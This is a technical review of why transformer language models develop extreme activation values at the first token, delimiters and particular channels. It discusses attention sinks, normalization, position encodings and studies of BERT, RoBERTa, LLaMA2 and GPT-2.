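# Why the largest activations in transformers sit on the first token, delimiters and particular positions

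## What outlier channels are and at which tokens they are extreme

Transformers, the neural networks behind almost all current large language models, split text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks). They represent each token as a long vector of numbers and update these vectors layer by layer to predict the next token. Most of the numbers stay small, but in most transformer language models a few entries of the vector reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. These entries are the same whatever the text, and in many models they become this large almost only at the first token of the input and at some punctuation marks.

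These values cause practical problems for engineers. A model needs less memory and computation when its numbers take up 8 bits or fewer, but if a whole block of numbers shares one scale, a single huge entry leaves too few distinct levels for the others. Huge entries can also break ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Google's Gemma-3 models they exceeded the largest number the format can hold and turned into infinities. Research on the subject has grown quickly, and *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey of one closely related effect, covers more than 200 studies. Yet *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still calls the process by which a token acquires its extreme values "poorly understood".

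### The working parts of a transformer

The vector that the model carries along for each token is the residual stream, and each coordinate of it is a channel. LLaMA2-7B, a model from Meta with about seven billion parameters, has 4,096 channels and 32 layers. Each layer adds its result to the stream:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is everything the layer computes. A layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Since blocks only add to the stream, a large value that one block writes into a channel stays there until a later block adds its negative.

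An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies a token's vector by three trained matrices to obtain a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value vector $v$. For the token at position $i$, the head scores each token $j$ by the dot product of query and key, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

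$d_h$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The head's output $o_i$, called its value aggregation, is a weighted average of value vectors. Another matrix maps the outputs of all heads back into the residual stream. For each token, the weights sum to one, so a head must assign weight to some tokens even when none are relevant to it.

Models that generate text apply a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Each attention head enforces the mask by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity. The first token, at position 0, can therefore attend only to itself, and it is the only token that all others can attend to. BERT, an older Google model trained to fill in gaps in text, has no causal mask.

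The feed-forward block projects a token's vector into a wider space, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back. LLaMA models use a version called SwiGLU:

$$F(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for very positive ones. Because the block multiplies two projections of the same vector, its output can grow with the square of its input. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trace the extreme values mainly to this block.

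Normalization keeps the scale of the vectors under control. LayerNorm subtracts a vector's mean $\mu$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$. RMSNorm, the variant in LLaMA models, divides by the root mean square of the $d$ channels:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma}\, g_i + b_i, \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}\, g_i$$

The gain $g$ and the bias $b$ are trained parameters, one per channel. Both formulas work on one token at a time, and in both a single huge entry affects all the others because it inflates the denominator. For example, a token's vector in LLaMA2-7B could realistically have 2,622 in one of its 4,096 channels, 1,547 in another and about 0.2 in the rest. Its root mean square is about 48. Before the gain is applied, RMSNorm turns the two large entries into roughly 55 and 33, and an ordinary entry into 0.004. Without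 the two large entries, an ordinary entry would come out near 1. The next block therefore receives, in effect, a vector with two non-zero entries.

Transformers differ in where they normalize. In the pre-norm design, which GPT-2 and the LLaMA models use, each block reads a normalized copy of the stream and adds its output to the unnormalized one, $x + F(\text{Norm}(x))$, so nothing limits how large the stream can become. The post-norm design of BERT normalizes the sum, $\text{Norm}(x + F(x))$, so every entry is rescaled at each block and cannot exceed about $\sqrt{d}$ before the gain and bias are applied.

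### Four ways of encoding position

Apart from the mask, attention does not depend on token order, so shuffling the earlier tokens leaves the weighted average the same. Designers have added information about order in several ways.

BERT and GPT-2 learn one position vector $p_t$ for each absolute position $t$ and add it to the embedding of the token there, so the residual stream starts as $h_0(t) = e(x_t) + p_t$. Every first token therefore has the same vector $p_0$ added to its embedding. The original transformer instead added fixed periodic functions of position to the embeddings.

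The LLaMA and Mistral models use rotary encoding, or RoPE. Each head rotates its queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position before taking the dot product, and nothing is added to the embedding. Rotating both by the same angle leaves the dot product unchanged, so the score depends on position only through the distance between the two tokens. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, write the score as $q_i R_{\Theta,\,j-i}\, k_j^{\top}$, where $R$ is a rotation matrix with no trained parameters.

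ALiBi (attention with linear biases) adds a fixed penalty, proportional to the distance $i-j$, to the attention score and leaves the queries and keys unchanged. The MPT models use it.

Some models have no position encoding (NoPE), so their attention heads compute the plain dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$. The causal mask still provides some position information, because it gives each token a different number of predecessors.

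Of these four schemes, only learned vectors add position information directly to the residual stream. With rotary encoding, ALiBi or no encoding, the word "the" enters the first layer as the same vector at position 0 and at position 500. If its residual stream later contains an enormous value at only one of these positions, attention must have introduced the difference, because the feed-forward and normalization steps process each token separately, without access to its position.

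### Two patterns that share the name "outlier"

Researchers call a channel an outlier if its activations are large at nearly every token, or if they are extreme at a few tokens and ordinary at nearly all others. The two patterns look alike in a list of maximum values but quite different on a plot of channels against tokens.

The first pattern became prominent through work on 8-bit arithmetic. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) counted a channel as an outlier feature if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. They set these thresholds empirically, choosing 6 because handling values above it with extra precision stopped the loss of accuracy. As models grew from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outlier features rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions rose from 35% to about 75%.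 A model with 6.7 billion parameters produced about 150,000 outlying values on a text of 2,048 tokens, all in six channels.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, described the second pattern. They fed short sentences to LLaMA2-7B and looked at the residual stream in a middle layer. Among roughly 40,000 values the median magnitude was about 0.2, and the largest value was about 2,000, ten thousand times as much. At most four values stood out in this way. They lay in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. Sun and colleagues named such single values massive activations and gave a deliberately loose criterion: a magnitude above 100 that is also at least about 1,000 times the median. Owen and colleagues later wrote it as a test for a whole model:

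$$\max|h| > 100 \quad \text{and} \quad \max|h| \ge 1000 \cdot \text{median}|h|$$

The cut-off is a convention, and how sharply it separates the largest values from the rest varies by model. In LLaMA2-13B the second-largest value is 781 and the third is 51, so almost any threshold would pick out the same two. In LLaMA2-7B the fifth-largest value is 157, nearly 800 times the median, and a slightly looser cut-off would include it.

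Sun and colleagues treat the two patterns as different in kind. A massive activation is a single number at a particular channel and token, whereas an outlier feature is a whole channel across all tokens. When they applied the 2022 definition to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, they found 10 and 25 outlier features, none of which was a channel with massive activations. This result follows partly from the definition. In a text of 4,096 tokens, 6% of positions is about 246, so a channel that is extreme at two tokens would qualify only if it also exceeded 6 at about 244 others. The check still shows that channels 1415 and 2533 are ordinary at almost all other tokens.

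That separation does not hold in every model. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found channels in GPT2-Medium that are large at all positions and most extreme at the first token (*From Attention to Activation*). Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, where channel 1423 exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is also persistently large at most others (*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*). They call the persistent pattern a residual sink.

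One channel can therefore carry both patterns, but a channel can also be large at every token without being extreme at the first. Qwen3-Next, which multiplies its attention output by a trained gate, has no prominent massive activations (the largest value in its residual stream is 38.5), yet its channel 1572 is consistently higher than the rest across tokens. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI that gives each head a trained place to put surplus attention, also has residual sinks but no massive activations. These models differ in many ways besides their attention blocks, so this comparison alone doesn't establish what removed the massive activations.

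### Which tokens carry massive activations

To find out where massive activations sit, Sun and colleagues ran 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each through a range of models. The channels never varied within a model. The tokens did vary, though within narrow limits. Their three main examples show the range:

| Model | Channels | Largest value | Median | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B | 2100, 4743 | 1,264 | 0.4 | First token only |
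| LLaMA2-7B | 1415, 2533 | 2,622 | 0.2 | First token; first full stop or newline |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | 7,100 | 0.3 | First token; delimiters; some words such as "and" and "of" |

Other models fit one of the same three descriptions. GPT-2 and MPT resemble LLaMA2-13B, with massive activations only at the first token. LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2 resemble Mixtral. In LLaMA2-70B, massive activations can exceed 15,000 and also occur at some numerals in dates. Fine-tuning for chat changed little, except that Mixtral no longer had massive activations at newlines.

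The first token appears in every row, whatever position encoding the model uses. GPT-2 has learned vectors, LLaMA2-13B has rotary encoding and MPT has ALiBi, yet all three have massive activations at the first token and nowhere else. GPT-2 may well produce its extreme value through its learned vector for position 0, but that cannot be the general explanation. The models differ more on delimiters. The 7B, 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA2 have closely related designs but fall into three different groups, so architecture alone does not determine which other tokens have massive activations.

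Position has some influence even at delimiters. In LLaMA2-7B, only the first full stop or newline carries the extreme values. In Mixtral, the affected tokens are mostly early in a long text.

"First token" in this survey means an ordinary word. Many models expect a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at position 0, but Sun and colleagues left it out of their main experiments, so in "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." the extreme values fell on "Summer". A BOS token always has the same identity and position, so it can't be used to separate the effects of the two. Owen and colleagues tested models both with and without a BOS token. With it, they found massive activations in seventeen of eighteen models, all except OLMo-2-7B.

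Massive activations also occur only in certain layers. In LLaMA2-7B they appear abruptly in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then vanish. Sun, Canziani and colleagues add that the affected channels spike together and in almost fixed proportions. The four values that the 2024 study measured in LLaMA2-7B fit this pattern, since the ratios of 2,622 to 1,547 and of 802 to 477 are both about 1.7. This suggests that both channels have a common trigger.

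### Attention sinks and the sink rate

The tokens with massive activations also tend to receive a large share of the attention in many heads, regardless of their meaning. Xiao and colleagues described this effect in 2023 and called such tokens attention sinks. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues saw attention concentrate on the first token and the first delimiter from layer 3 onwards, directly after the massive activations appear.

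Comparing models requires a number for this. Gu and colleagues take the average attention that a token receives from itself and from all later tokens, and then count the heads in which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. For a text of $T$ tokens numbered from 0, and a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads each, the sink rate of the token at position $k$ is

$$\text{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\alpha_k^{\ell,h} > \epsilon\right], \qquad \alpha_k^{\ell,h} = \frac{1}{T-k}\sum_{i=k}^{T-1} a_{ik}^{\ell,h}$$

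where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. They chose $\epsilon = 0.3$, conceding that no principle dictates the choice, and they hold the text length fixed, typically at 64 tokens, because the rate falls as texts grow longer. On natural text the first token's sink rate was 77% in GPT2-XL, 92% in LLaMA2-7B and 99% in LLaMA3-8B.

The sink rate is not interchangeable with other measures of the same effect, such as the two that Kaul and colleagues report for GPT2-Medium. In that model, they report, the first token receives 52% of all attention and is the most attended token for 76% of query-head pairs.

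Normalization connects the extreme values to the attention pattern. As the worked example showed, it reduces a token with massive activations to a vector with a couple of non-zero entries, which hardly change from text to text. This makes the token's key nearly constant too, so a head can learn queries that point towards it. The token receives high attention because of its key's direction, not its key's length. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is much shorter than the average key but lies at a much smaller angle to the queries. Sinks can therefore serve as indirect evidence about massive activations, but with some caution, because the definition of a sink doesn't require an extreme value in the residual stream.

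### Purpose or by-product

Researchers disagree about whether these extreme activations have a function and, if so, what it is. Sun and colleagues regard massive activations as constants that the model needs and stores at tokens that carry little meaning, partly because setting four of them to zero makes LLaMA2-7B collapse. Qiu and colleagues argue that outliers serve to rescale the rest of the vector through normalization. Kaul and colleagues attribute the large channels to Adam, the standard training algorithm, and the attention on the first token to the softmax together with the causal mask. Sun, Canziani and colleagues think that massive activations and attention sinks coincide largely because of the pre-norm design.

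*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes two small models, of 160 and 290 million parameters, whose designers had split the residual stream so that a protected part held only the answer. The first-token outlier reappeared inside the protected part. This persistence alone doesn't show whether the outlier is useful or a side effect of features that the redesign left in place, because it would reappear in either case.

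The concentration of extreme values at particular positions could be purposeful or a by-product. It is purposeful if training produced it because it lowers the prediction error and because those positions in particular are good places for it. It is a by-product if the mask, the normalization and the training algorithm would put extreme values there whether or not they helped. The value and its location can have different explanations. A model might depend on having an extreme value somewhere, while its place at position 0 is a side effect of the mask. A model might also have come to depend on a value that first arose as a by-product.

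## Learned position vectors in BERT and RoBERTa

A model with learned position vectors can mark position 0 with an unusual number in the vector $p_0$, which it adds to whatever token comes first. BERT has such a number. But from the first layer on, almost every token in BERT has an extreme value in the same channel, so this is a persistent outlier rather than a massive activation at one token. RoBERTa, a version of BERT that Facebook trained for longer and on more text, shows the same pattern. Researchers have asked whether these extreme values are due to position in both models.

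### Extreme values in the position tables

In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2021) ran 10,000 sentences from a dataset of film reviews and a dataset of Quora questions through the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which have 12 layers and 768 channels. The layers after the input layer produced 3.68 million token vectors in BERT and 3.59 million in RoBERTa. In BERT, channel 557 held the lowest value in 96.60% of the vectors. In RoBERTa, channel 588 held the highest value in every vector, and channel 77 held the lowest in 88.19%. These outliers are far smaller than those in LLaMA2 because both models normalize after every block, and a normalized entry in a 768-channel vector cannot exceed about 28 before the gain and bias are applied.

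BERT's input is a sum of three vectors: one for the token, one for the segment (which of two passages the token belongs to) and one for the position. Luo and colleagues examined the three separately and found the outlier only in the vector for the first position. That vector has two extreme entries, and its lowest entry is in channel 557.

In RoBERTa, the fourth position vector stands out, with four extreme entries that include channels 77 and 588. It is the fourth rather than the first because of how RoBERTa numbers its positions. The position table has 514 rows although the model reads at most 512 tokens, a mismatch that a user asked about in the forum thread *Different size of Roberta-base tokenizer and model embedding*. In Hugging Face's code, numbering begins one row after the row for padding, the filler that brings short texts to a common length. MindNLP, a software library with its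 own copy of the model, sets the padding row to 1, counting from 0. Row 0 is therefore unused, row 1 is for padding, row 2 is for the symbol that opens every text, and row 3, the fourth row, is for the first ordinary token.

So the extreme vector in RoBERTa is not the one for the opening symbol. Channel 588 is the largest entry in 510 of the 511 position vectors (99.8%) from the fourth row to the last, so RoBERTa's table adds a high value in this channel to almost every ordinary token. Because the value is high in almost every row, it does little to distinguish one position from another, and in this respect the table works more like a constant offset than a code for position.

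### From one position vector to every token

In BERT, only the first position vector is extreme in channel 557, yet nearly all tokens are extreme there one layer later. Luo and colleagues attribute this to LayerNorm, which BERT applies to the input sum and again after each attention and feed-forward block. LayerNorm computes a separate mean and standard deviation for each token, but all tokens share a channel's gain and bias.

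On their account, normalization alone would erase the outlier from the first position vector. Because the network relies on this channel, training gives it an unusual gain or bias that restores the value. These parameters apply to every token, so every token acquires the outlier, and the residual connections carry it up through the layers.

The trained parameters partly fit this account. In the LayerNorm after attention, BERT's gain for channel 557 is among the six largest in each of the first ten layers and the largest in the first three. RoBERTa's bias for channel 588 is one of the two largest in every layer. Its gain for channel 77 in the LayerNorm after the feed-forward block is among the seven largest from the second layer to the tenth.

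The middle step is a conjecture, which Luo and colleagues introduce with "we hypothesize". They examined finished models, so they didn't observe training enlarge a gain to preserve a position vector. A larger gain also wouldn't by itself explain why channel 557 is lowest in 96.6% of vectors, because a gain only multiplies the values already there and moves nothing between tokens. A gain of 3 would turn normalized entries of −1 and +1 into −3 and +3, making the channel unusually low at one token and unusually high at the next. For the channel to be lowest so often, its value must already lie well below the mean at nearly every token, or a bias must push it there. A bias doesn't need position information to do this, since it adds the same amount at every position.

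The first token could also affect other tokens through attention, because every token in BERT can attend to it. However, Luo and colleagues mention earlier work which found that the vectors an attention head reads from the first token have the smallest norm, so they would add little to other tokens.

Upward propagation explains the outliers in the larger models less well. In BERT-large, which has 24 layers, the outlier is in channel 896 for the first ten layers, then in channel 678 up to layer 17, channel 122 up to layer 19 and channel 928 up to layer 23. The final layer has none. A value that entered with the position vectors and travelled up the residual stream would stay in its channel, so at least three of these four outliers must arise inside the network.

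### What the position probe measures

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the outlier channels contain information about position. For each layer they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a token's position in the sentence from its vector. The probe is a matrix of 768 × 300 weights without a bias term. It scores each of 300 possible positions by a weighted sum of the 768 channel values and picks the highest-scoring position.

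Earlier work had judged a channel's importance by the size of its weight. But a large weight on a channel that is close to zero hardly affects the score, so Luo and colleagues multiplied the weight by the channel's value:

$$c(i) = |w_i \cdot v_i|$$

The probe predicted position almost perfectly from the lowest three layers and less accurately from higher ones, and RoBERTa's upper layers retained more positional information than BERT's. Channel 557 contributed most in every layer of BERT, and channel 588 contributed most in every layer of RoBERTa. Luo and colleagues conclude from this that the outliers are related to position.

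The score is a weak basis for that conclusion, because it can be high simply when $v_i$ is large. In a made-up example, a value of 10 with a weight of 0.05 contributes 0.5, while a value of 0.5 with a weight of 0.5 contributes only 0.25. The outliers are also nearly constant; Luo and colleagues note, in discussing another measure, that they "show little variance across vectors". A channel with the same value at every token contains no information about position, but it does add a fixed amount to each position's score, as the missing bias term would have done. Early positions are much more common than late ones in a collection of short sentences, so using a constant channel this way would help the probe even if the channel contained no positional information. Retraining the probe without channels 557 and 588 would have been a better test, but Luo and colleagues don't report doing so.

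### Training without position vectors

Their most direct evidence comes from two RoBERTa-base models that they trained from scratch on English Wikipedia, one with position vectors and one without. Both runs used the same settings and lasted 200,000 steps, with 256 sequences per step. Channel 81 held the maximum in 82.56% of all vectors in the model with position vectors, while no outlier channel appeared in the other model. The outlier channel differs from the published model's because it depends on the random starting weights.

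The second model, however, had hardly learned its task. Its validation perplexity was 354.0, against 4.3 for the model with position vectors. A perplexity of 354 means that the model was as uncertain about the hidden token as if it were choosing among 354 equally likely candidates. It failed because, without position vectors, every masked token in a sentence enters the network as the same vector, and attention without a causal mask treats them all alike. The model must therefore make the same prediction for every masked token, based on the remaining words without their order.

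Removing the position vectors thus changed two things, and either could have made the outliers vanish. There is some reason to suspect the model's failure to learn. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) trained an 8-layer BERT on books and saved it every 2,000 steps. At around step 50,000, the LayerNorm parameters of what became the outlier channel began to drift from their starting values, and at roughly the same point the training loss and perplexity began to fall. If outliers develop as a model learns to use context, a model that never gets that far would lack them with or without position vectors. But both changes also came at the end of the warm-up, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises, so their timing doesn't prove that they are linked.

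The experiment, with one run per condition, shows that RoBERTa doesn't develop outliers when it has no information about word order. It doesn't show whether the position vectors are the source of the outliers or are only needed to learn the task. A better test would use an encoder that learns word order by other means.

### LayerNorm parameters as carriers

Kovaleva and colleagues looked for outliers in the parameters rather than the activations. They counted a channel as an outlier if, in at least half of the layers, both the gain and the bias of the layer's last LayerNorm were at least three standard deviations from the average in that channel. For RoBERTa they lowered the threshold to two standard deviations, and for BERT-large they required only a third of the layers. In the uncased version of BERT-base they found channels 308 and 381. They did not find 557, but this is not a contradiction,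 because they discovered that copies of BERT-base from different repositories have outliers in different channels and with different signs. Their candidates for RoBERTa-base include channels 77 and 588, which Luo and colleagues also reported.

Their figures for each layer show that both gain and bias can contribute to an outlier, in proportions that change from layer to layer. In BERT's first layer, channel 308 has a bias of −1.325, about 13 standard deviations below the average, and one of the smallest gains, so the LayerNorm outputs nearly the same negative number for every token. In layer 9, the channel's bias is an unremarkable 0.129, but its gain of 1.618 is the largest of all 768 and about twice the average, so the LayerNorm amplifies whatever the channel already contains. Channel 381 has an exceptionally small gain in nearly every layer, and its bias reaches 1.234 by layer 11.

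These few numbers matter a great deal to the finished model. Setting the gain and bias of both channels to zero in all layers changes 48 of BERT-base's 110 million parameters. It raised the loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53, whereas zeroing two random channels raised it only to 2.31. In RoBERTa-base, the same treatment raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85. Size alone doesn't account for this: when Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the 24 largest biases in BERT wherever they occurred, along with the matching gains, the loss reached only 3.42. An outlier does the most damage when removed from the same channel throughout the network. (Luo and colleagues cleared their outlier channels only in vectors that the model had already computed, and found little effect on classification.)

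Kovaleva and colleagues found abnormally large values in the outlier channels at up to 95% of tokens. They then zeroed selected weights in the token, segment and position embeddings and in the LayerNorm that follows them, and the large values remained. The outliers in a trained BERT-base therefore do not depend on an extreme entry in the position table, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they spread upwards from $p_0$. The extreme entry in $p_0$ might still have given the channel its role early in training, before the LayerNorm parameters took over that role. Zeroing weights in a trained model can't rule this out.

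XLNet poses another difficulty for explaining outliers by learned position vectors. It adds no absolute position vectors to its input and instead uses the distance between tokens when computing attention scores. Yet when Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the LayerNorm parameters of two of its channels, the loss rose from 5.2 to 8.4. If these channels are outliers of the same kind as those in BERT and RoBERTa, such outliers can form without learned position vectors. That is uncertain, because Kovaleva and colleagues chose the XLNet channels by how much damage their removal did and did not report how large the activations were.

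LayerNorm's parameters explain how the outliers persist and why they reach every token, but not why training gave those parameters such unusual values. On this question, Kovaleva and colleagues write only that "it is not clear why these features emerge".

### Token frequency as a rival explanation

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, propose that outlier dimensions arise because a few tokens in the training text are very common and most are rare. They ran Wikipedia text through BERT-base and compared each token's value in channels 308 and 381 with its frequency in the training data. The correlation peaked at about 0.5, far higher than for randomly chosen channels. The correlation was strongest in the early layers for channel 308 and in layers 4 to 6 for channel 381.

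A correlation cannot show what causes what, so Puccetti and colleagues trained three 8-layer BERT models from the same starting weights on differently prepared text. The first received the separator symbol [SEP] after every sentence. The second received it only after every 256 tokens, which made it about ten times rarer. The third had separators after every sentence, but a random rare token replaced half of the occurrences of every token more common than one in 100,000. They then measured accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, before and after zeroing each outlier channel:

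| Training text | Accuracy of full model | Without its most damaging outlier | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% | 12.7 |
| [SEP] after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% | 31.8 |
| [SEP] after every sentence, frequent tokens thinned out | 76.8% | 74.4% | 2.4 |

The third model supports the frequency account. It had position vectors like the other two, but none of its channels became nearly as important, so position vectors alone are not enough to produce a damaging outlier. The second model is harder to reconcile with the account, at least for separators, because making [SEP] rarer left the model more dependent on its outlier. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that a model with a single outlier relies on it more heavily.

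This experiment has a confound much like the one in Luo and colleagues' retraining test. Thinning out frequent tokens made the model worse overall, which Puccetti and colleagues concede may partly explain why its outliers mattered less. It also disturbed word order. The most frequent tokens are punctuation marks and words such as "the" and "of", which hold sentences together, and replacing half of them with random rare words makes a token's position less informative about its role. Changing token frequency therefore also changed positional information to some degree. In addition, the table measures how much a model depends on a channel, not how extreme the channel's values are.

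Results outside language are mixed. Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in a protein model or an audio model, which they attributed to the models' small vocabularies of 30 to 40 tokens. They found two outlier channels in a Vision Transformer, which cuts images into patches. Removing both lowered its accuracy on a 100-category image test from 92.5% to 84.9%. Image patches do not come from a vocabulary with skewed word frequencies, so this result fits poorly with their conclusion that the skew of textual data causes outliers.

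They respond to the disagreement with Luo and colleagues by suggesting that both mechanisms may be at work, because one outlier in each model is most disruptive in the earlier or middle layers and the other near the output. But the layer in which a channel matters most doesn't show where its values came from. In RoBERTa, channel 588 stands out in nearly every position vector, and its values also follow token frequency, so frequency and position would not each account for a separate channel. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic: Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) examines the frequency link in language models more generally.

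### Can position be separated from identity at [CLS]?

Every BERT input begins with [CLS], a token whose final vector serves as a summary for classification. Because [CLS] occurs only at position 0, the network always receives its token embedding and the first position vector as the sum $e(\text{[CLS]}) + p_0$, along with a segment vector. The two vectors therefore receive identical gradients through the input during training. They can still end up different, because they start from different random values and because BERT also uses its token embeddings to score candidates at the output. But moving an extreme entry from $p_0$ to $e(\text{[CLS]})$ would leave the input sum unchanged, so finding the entry only in $p_0$ doesn't show that position matters and token identity doesn't.

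[CLS] also appears in every training sequence, so position 0 coincides with high token frequency as well. To address this, Puccetti and colleagues repeated their correlation without [CLS] and [SEP], and the overall trend remained. The link with frequency therefore holds among ordinary tokens and helps to explain differences between them, but it cannot explain why the extreme position vector in BERT is the first one. Puccetti and colleagues leave open whether the special symbols are connected to the outliers because of their role or only because they are so common.

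Separating the effect of [CLS] from that of position 0 would require inputs that break BERT's conventions, with [CLS] in the middle of a sentence or an ordinary word at the start. None of the three studies reports such a test. RoBERTa partly makes up for this because its extreme fourth position vector belongs to the first ordinary token, which changes from text to text, so no single token can explain the vector's extreme entries. The entries must still be connected with position in some way, even if only because texts tend to begin with certain kinds of words.

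### Position 0 without a causal mask

In an encoder such as BERT, the first token has no structural privilege. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes encoder attention as bidirectional, meaning that every token can attend to every other. For an encoder $A$ without any position encoding, a matrix $H$ of token vectors and any reordering $P$ of the tokens,

$$A(PH) = P\,A(H)$$

In an encoder without position encodings, reordering the tokens reorders their output vectors but doesn't otherwise change them, so an extreme value at position 0 would move with its token. Position 0 can therefore become special in an encoder only through the position encoding or through a token that always appears there. A decoder's causal mask breaks this symmetry even without a position encoding. The BERT results concern learned position vectors without a causal mask, so they don't necessarily apply to GPT-2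 or LLaMA, which are decoders.

Newer bidirectional models suggest what happens with neither a causal mask nor learned position vectors. Diffusion language models such as LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B generate text by filling in masked tokens over many rounds, and these two use rotary encoding. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds that their attention sinks appear at various positions and can move or vanish from one round to the next. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) adds that these sinks often fall on mask symbols and white space, and that the moving sink token consistently has the smallest norm. As one would expect without a causal mask, the sinks are not confined to the first token. Dream-7B depends more on positional cues than LLaDA-8B, though, and in a third model, MMaDA-8B, the sinks mostly stay in place. These results concern attention and vector norms, and do not show whether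 individual channels reach extreme values.

Encoders with rotary encoding would allow a more direct test of the position account, because they have no $p_0$ from which an outlier could spread. Two recent successors to BERT, ModernBERT (described in *Beyond Sequence Order*, 2026) and NeoBERT, use rotary encoding, but they also normalize before each block instead of after it, so comparing either with BERT would mix two changes. A comparison of designs in *NeoBERT* (2025) points to a better candidate, NomicBERT, which combines rotary encoding with BERT's post-norm LayerNorm. Like BERT-base, it has 12 layers and 768 channels, and it was trained on the same kind of text, books and Wikipedia. Its feed-forward block differs from BERT's because it is a SwiGLU, so even this comparison would not completely isolate the effect of position encoding. Persistent outliers in NomicBERT would show that an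 encoder can develop them without learned position vectors. Their absence would support Luo and colleagues better than their own retraining test does, because NomicBERT can use word order, unlike their model without position vectors.

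## How GPT-2 turns its first position vector into an extreme value

GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI, has learned position vectors like BERT's, but Sun and colleagues found that its massive activations occur only on the first token. Any token can occupy position 0 in GPT-2, so researchers can change the token and its position vector separately, which BERT's fixed [CLS] symbol makes difficult.

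In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) studied the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, 12 layers and 768 channels. They conclude that the first feed-forward block converts the first position vector, $p_0$, into a few extreme values, and that attention heads in later layers respond to these values wherever they occur.

### From the position vector to three outlier channels

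To describe what a position vector has become by the end of the first layer, Ran-Milo and colleagues define the effective positional encoding, or EPE:

$$\text{EPE}_i = \text{MLP}(p_i) + p_i$$

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, another name for the feed-forward block, and here refers to the one in the first layer. The formula sends the position vector through this block without a token and adds the block's output to its input, as the residual connection does. GPT-2 never processes a position vector alone in normal use, so the EPE is a calculated estimate of the vector's contribution.

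Most of the 768 entries of $\text{EPE}_0$ are close to zero, but those in channels 138, 378 and 447 have magnitudes more than 15 standard deviations above the average. Ran-Milo and colleagues call an entry a massive activation if its magnitude is at least three standard deviations above the average. This criterion is relative and doesn't include the minimum magnitude of 100 that Sun and colleagues require.

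The estimate could be poor, because a feed-forward block is nonlinear and may respond differently to a position vector once a token embedding is added to it. Ran-Milo and colleagues therefore computed the block's result for real tokens with and without the position vector and took the difference:

$$N_i = \big[x_i + \text{MLP}(x_i)\big] - \big[e_i + \text{MLP}(e_i)\big], \qquad x_i = e_i + p_i$$

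Here $e_i$ is the token embedding. The median cosine similarity between $N_i$ and $\text{EPE}_i$ exceeded 0.82 at every position and 0.99 at position 0. A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

This agreement is partly a result of how Ran-Milo and colleagues set up the check. Neither side of the comparison includes the attention block or the LayerNorm steps that GPT-2 applies before its feed-forward block. When they included the whole first layer, the median cosine at position 0 fell to 0.76. They could make this comparison only at position 0, since attention at every other position mixes in vectors from earlier tokens. A cosine of 0.76 means that $\text{EPE}_0$ accounts for about 58% of the squared length of the real change. Its direction is roughly right, but its definition leaves out part of what the first layer does to $p_0$.

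### How channel 447 reaches 3,000

The outliers in $\text{EPE}_0$ are only the starting point for the extreme value. In a 2025 online study, Dial followed channel 447 through the same model and found that it reached about 3,000 at the first position and was massive at no other position. Most of the increase came from the feed-forward block of layer 2, which is the third layer if Dial numbers layers from 0, as he does heads.

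That is later than the account of Ran-Milo and colleagues would suggest, since they report that later feed-forward blocks process the position signal much as the first one does, only more weakly. The two findings are compatible if the later block responds to what the first one has written. It might respond modestly to a bare position vector but hugely to a stream that already has three outlier channels. Neither study tested this directly.

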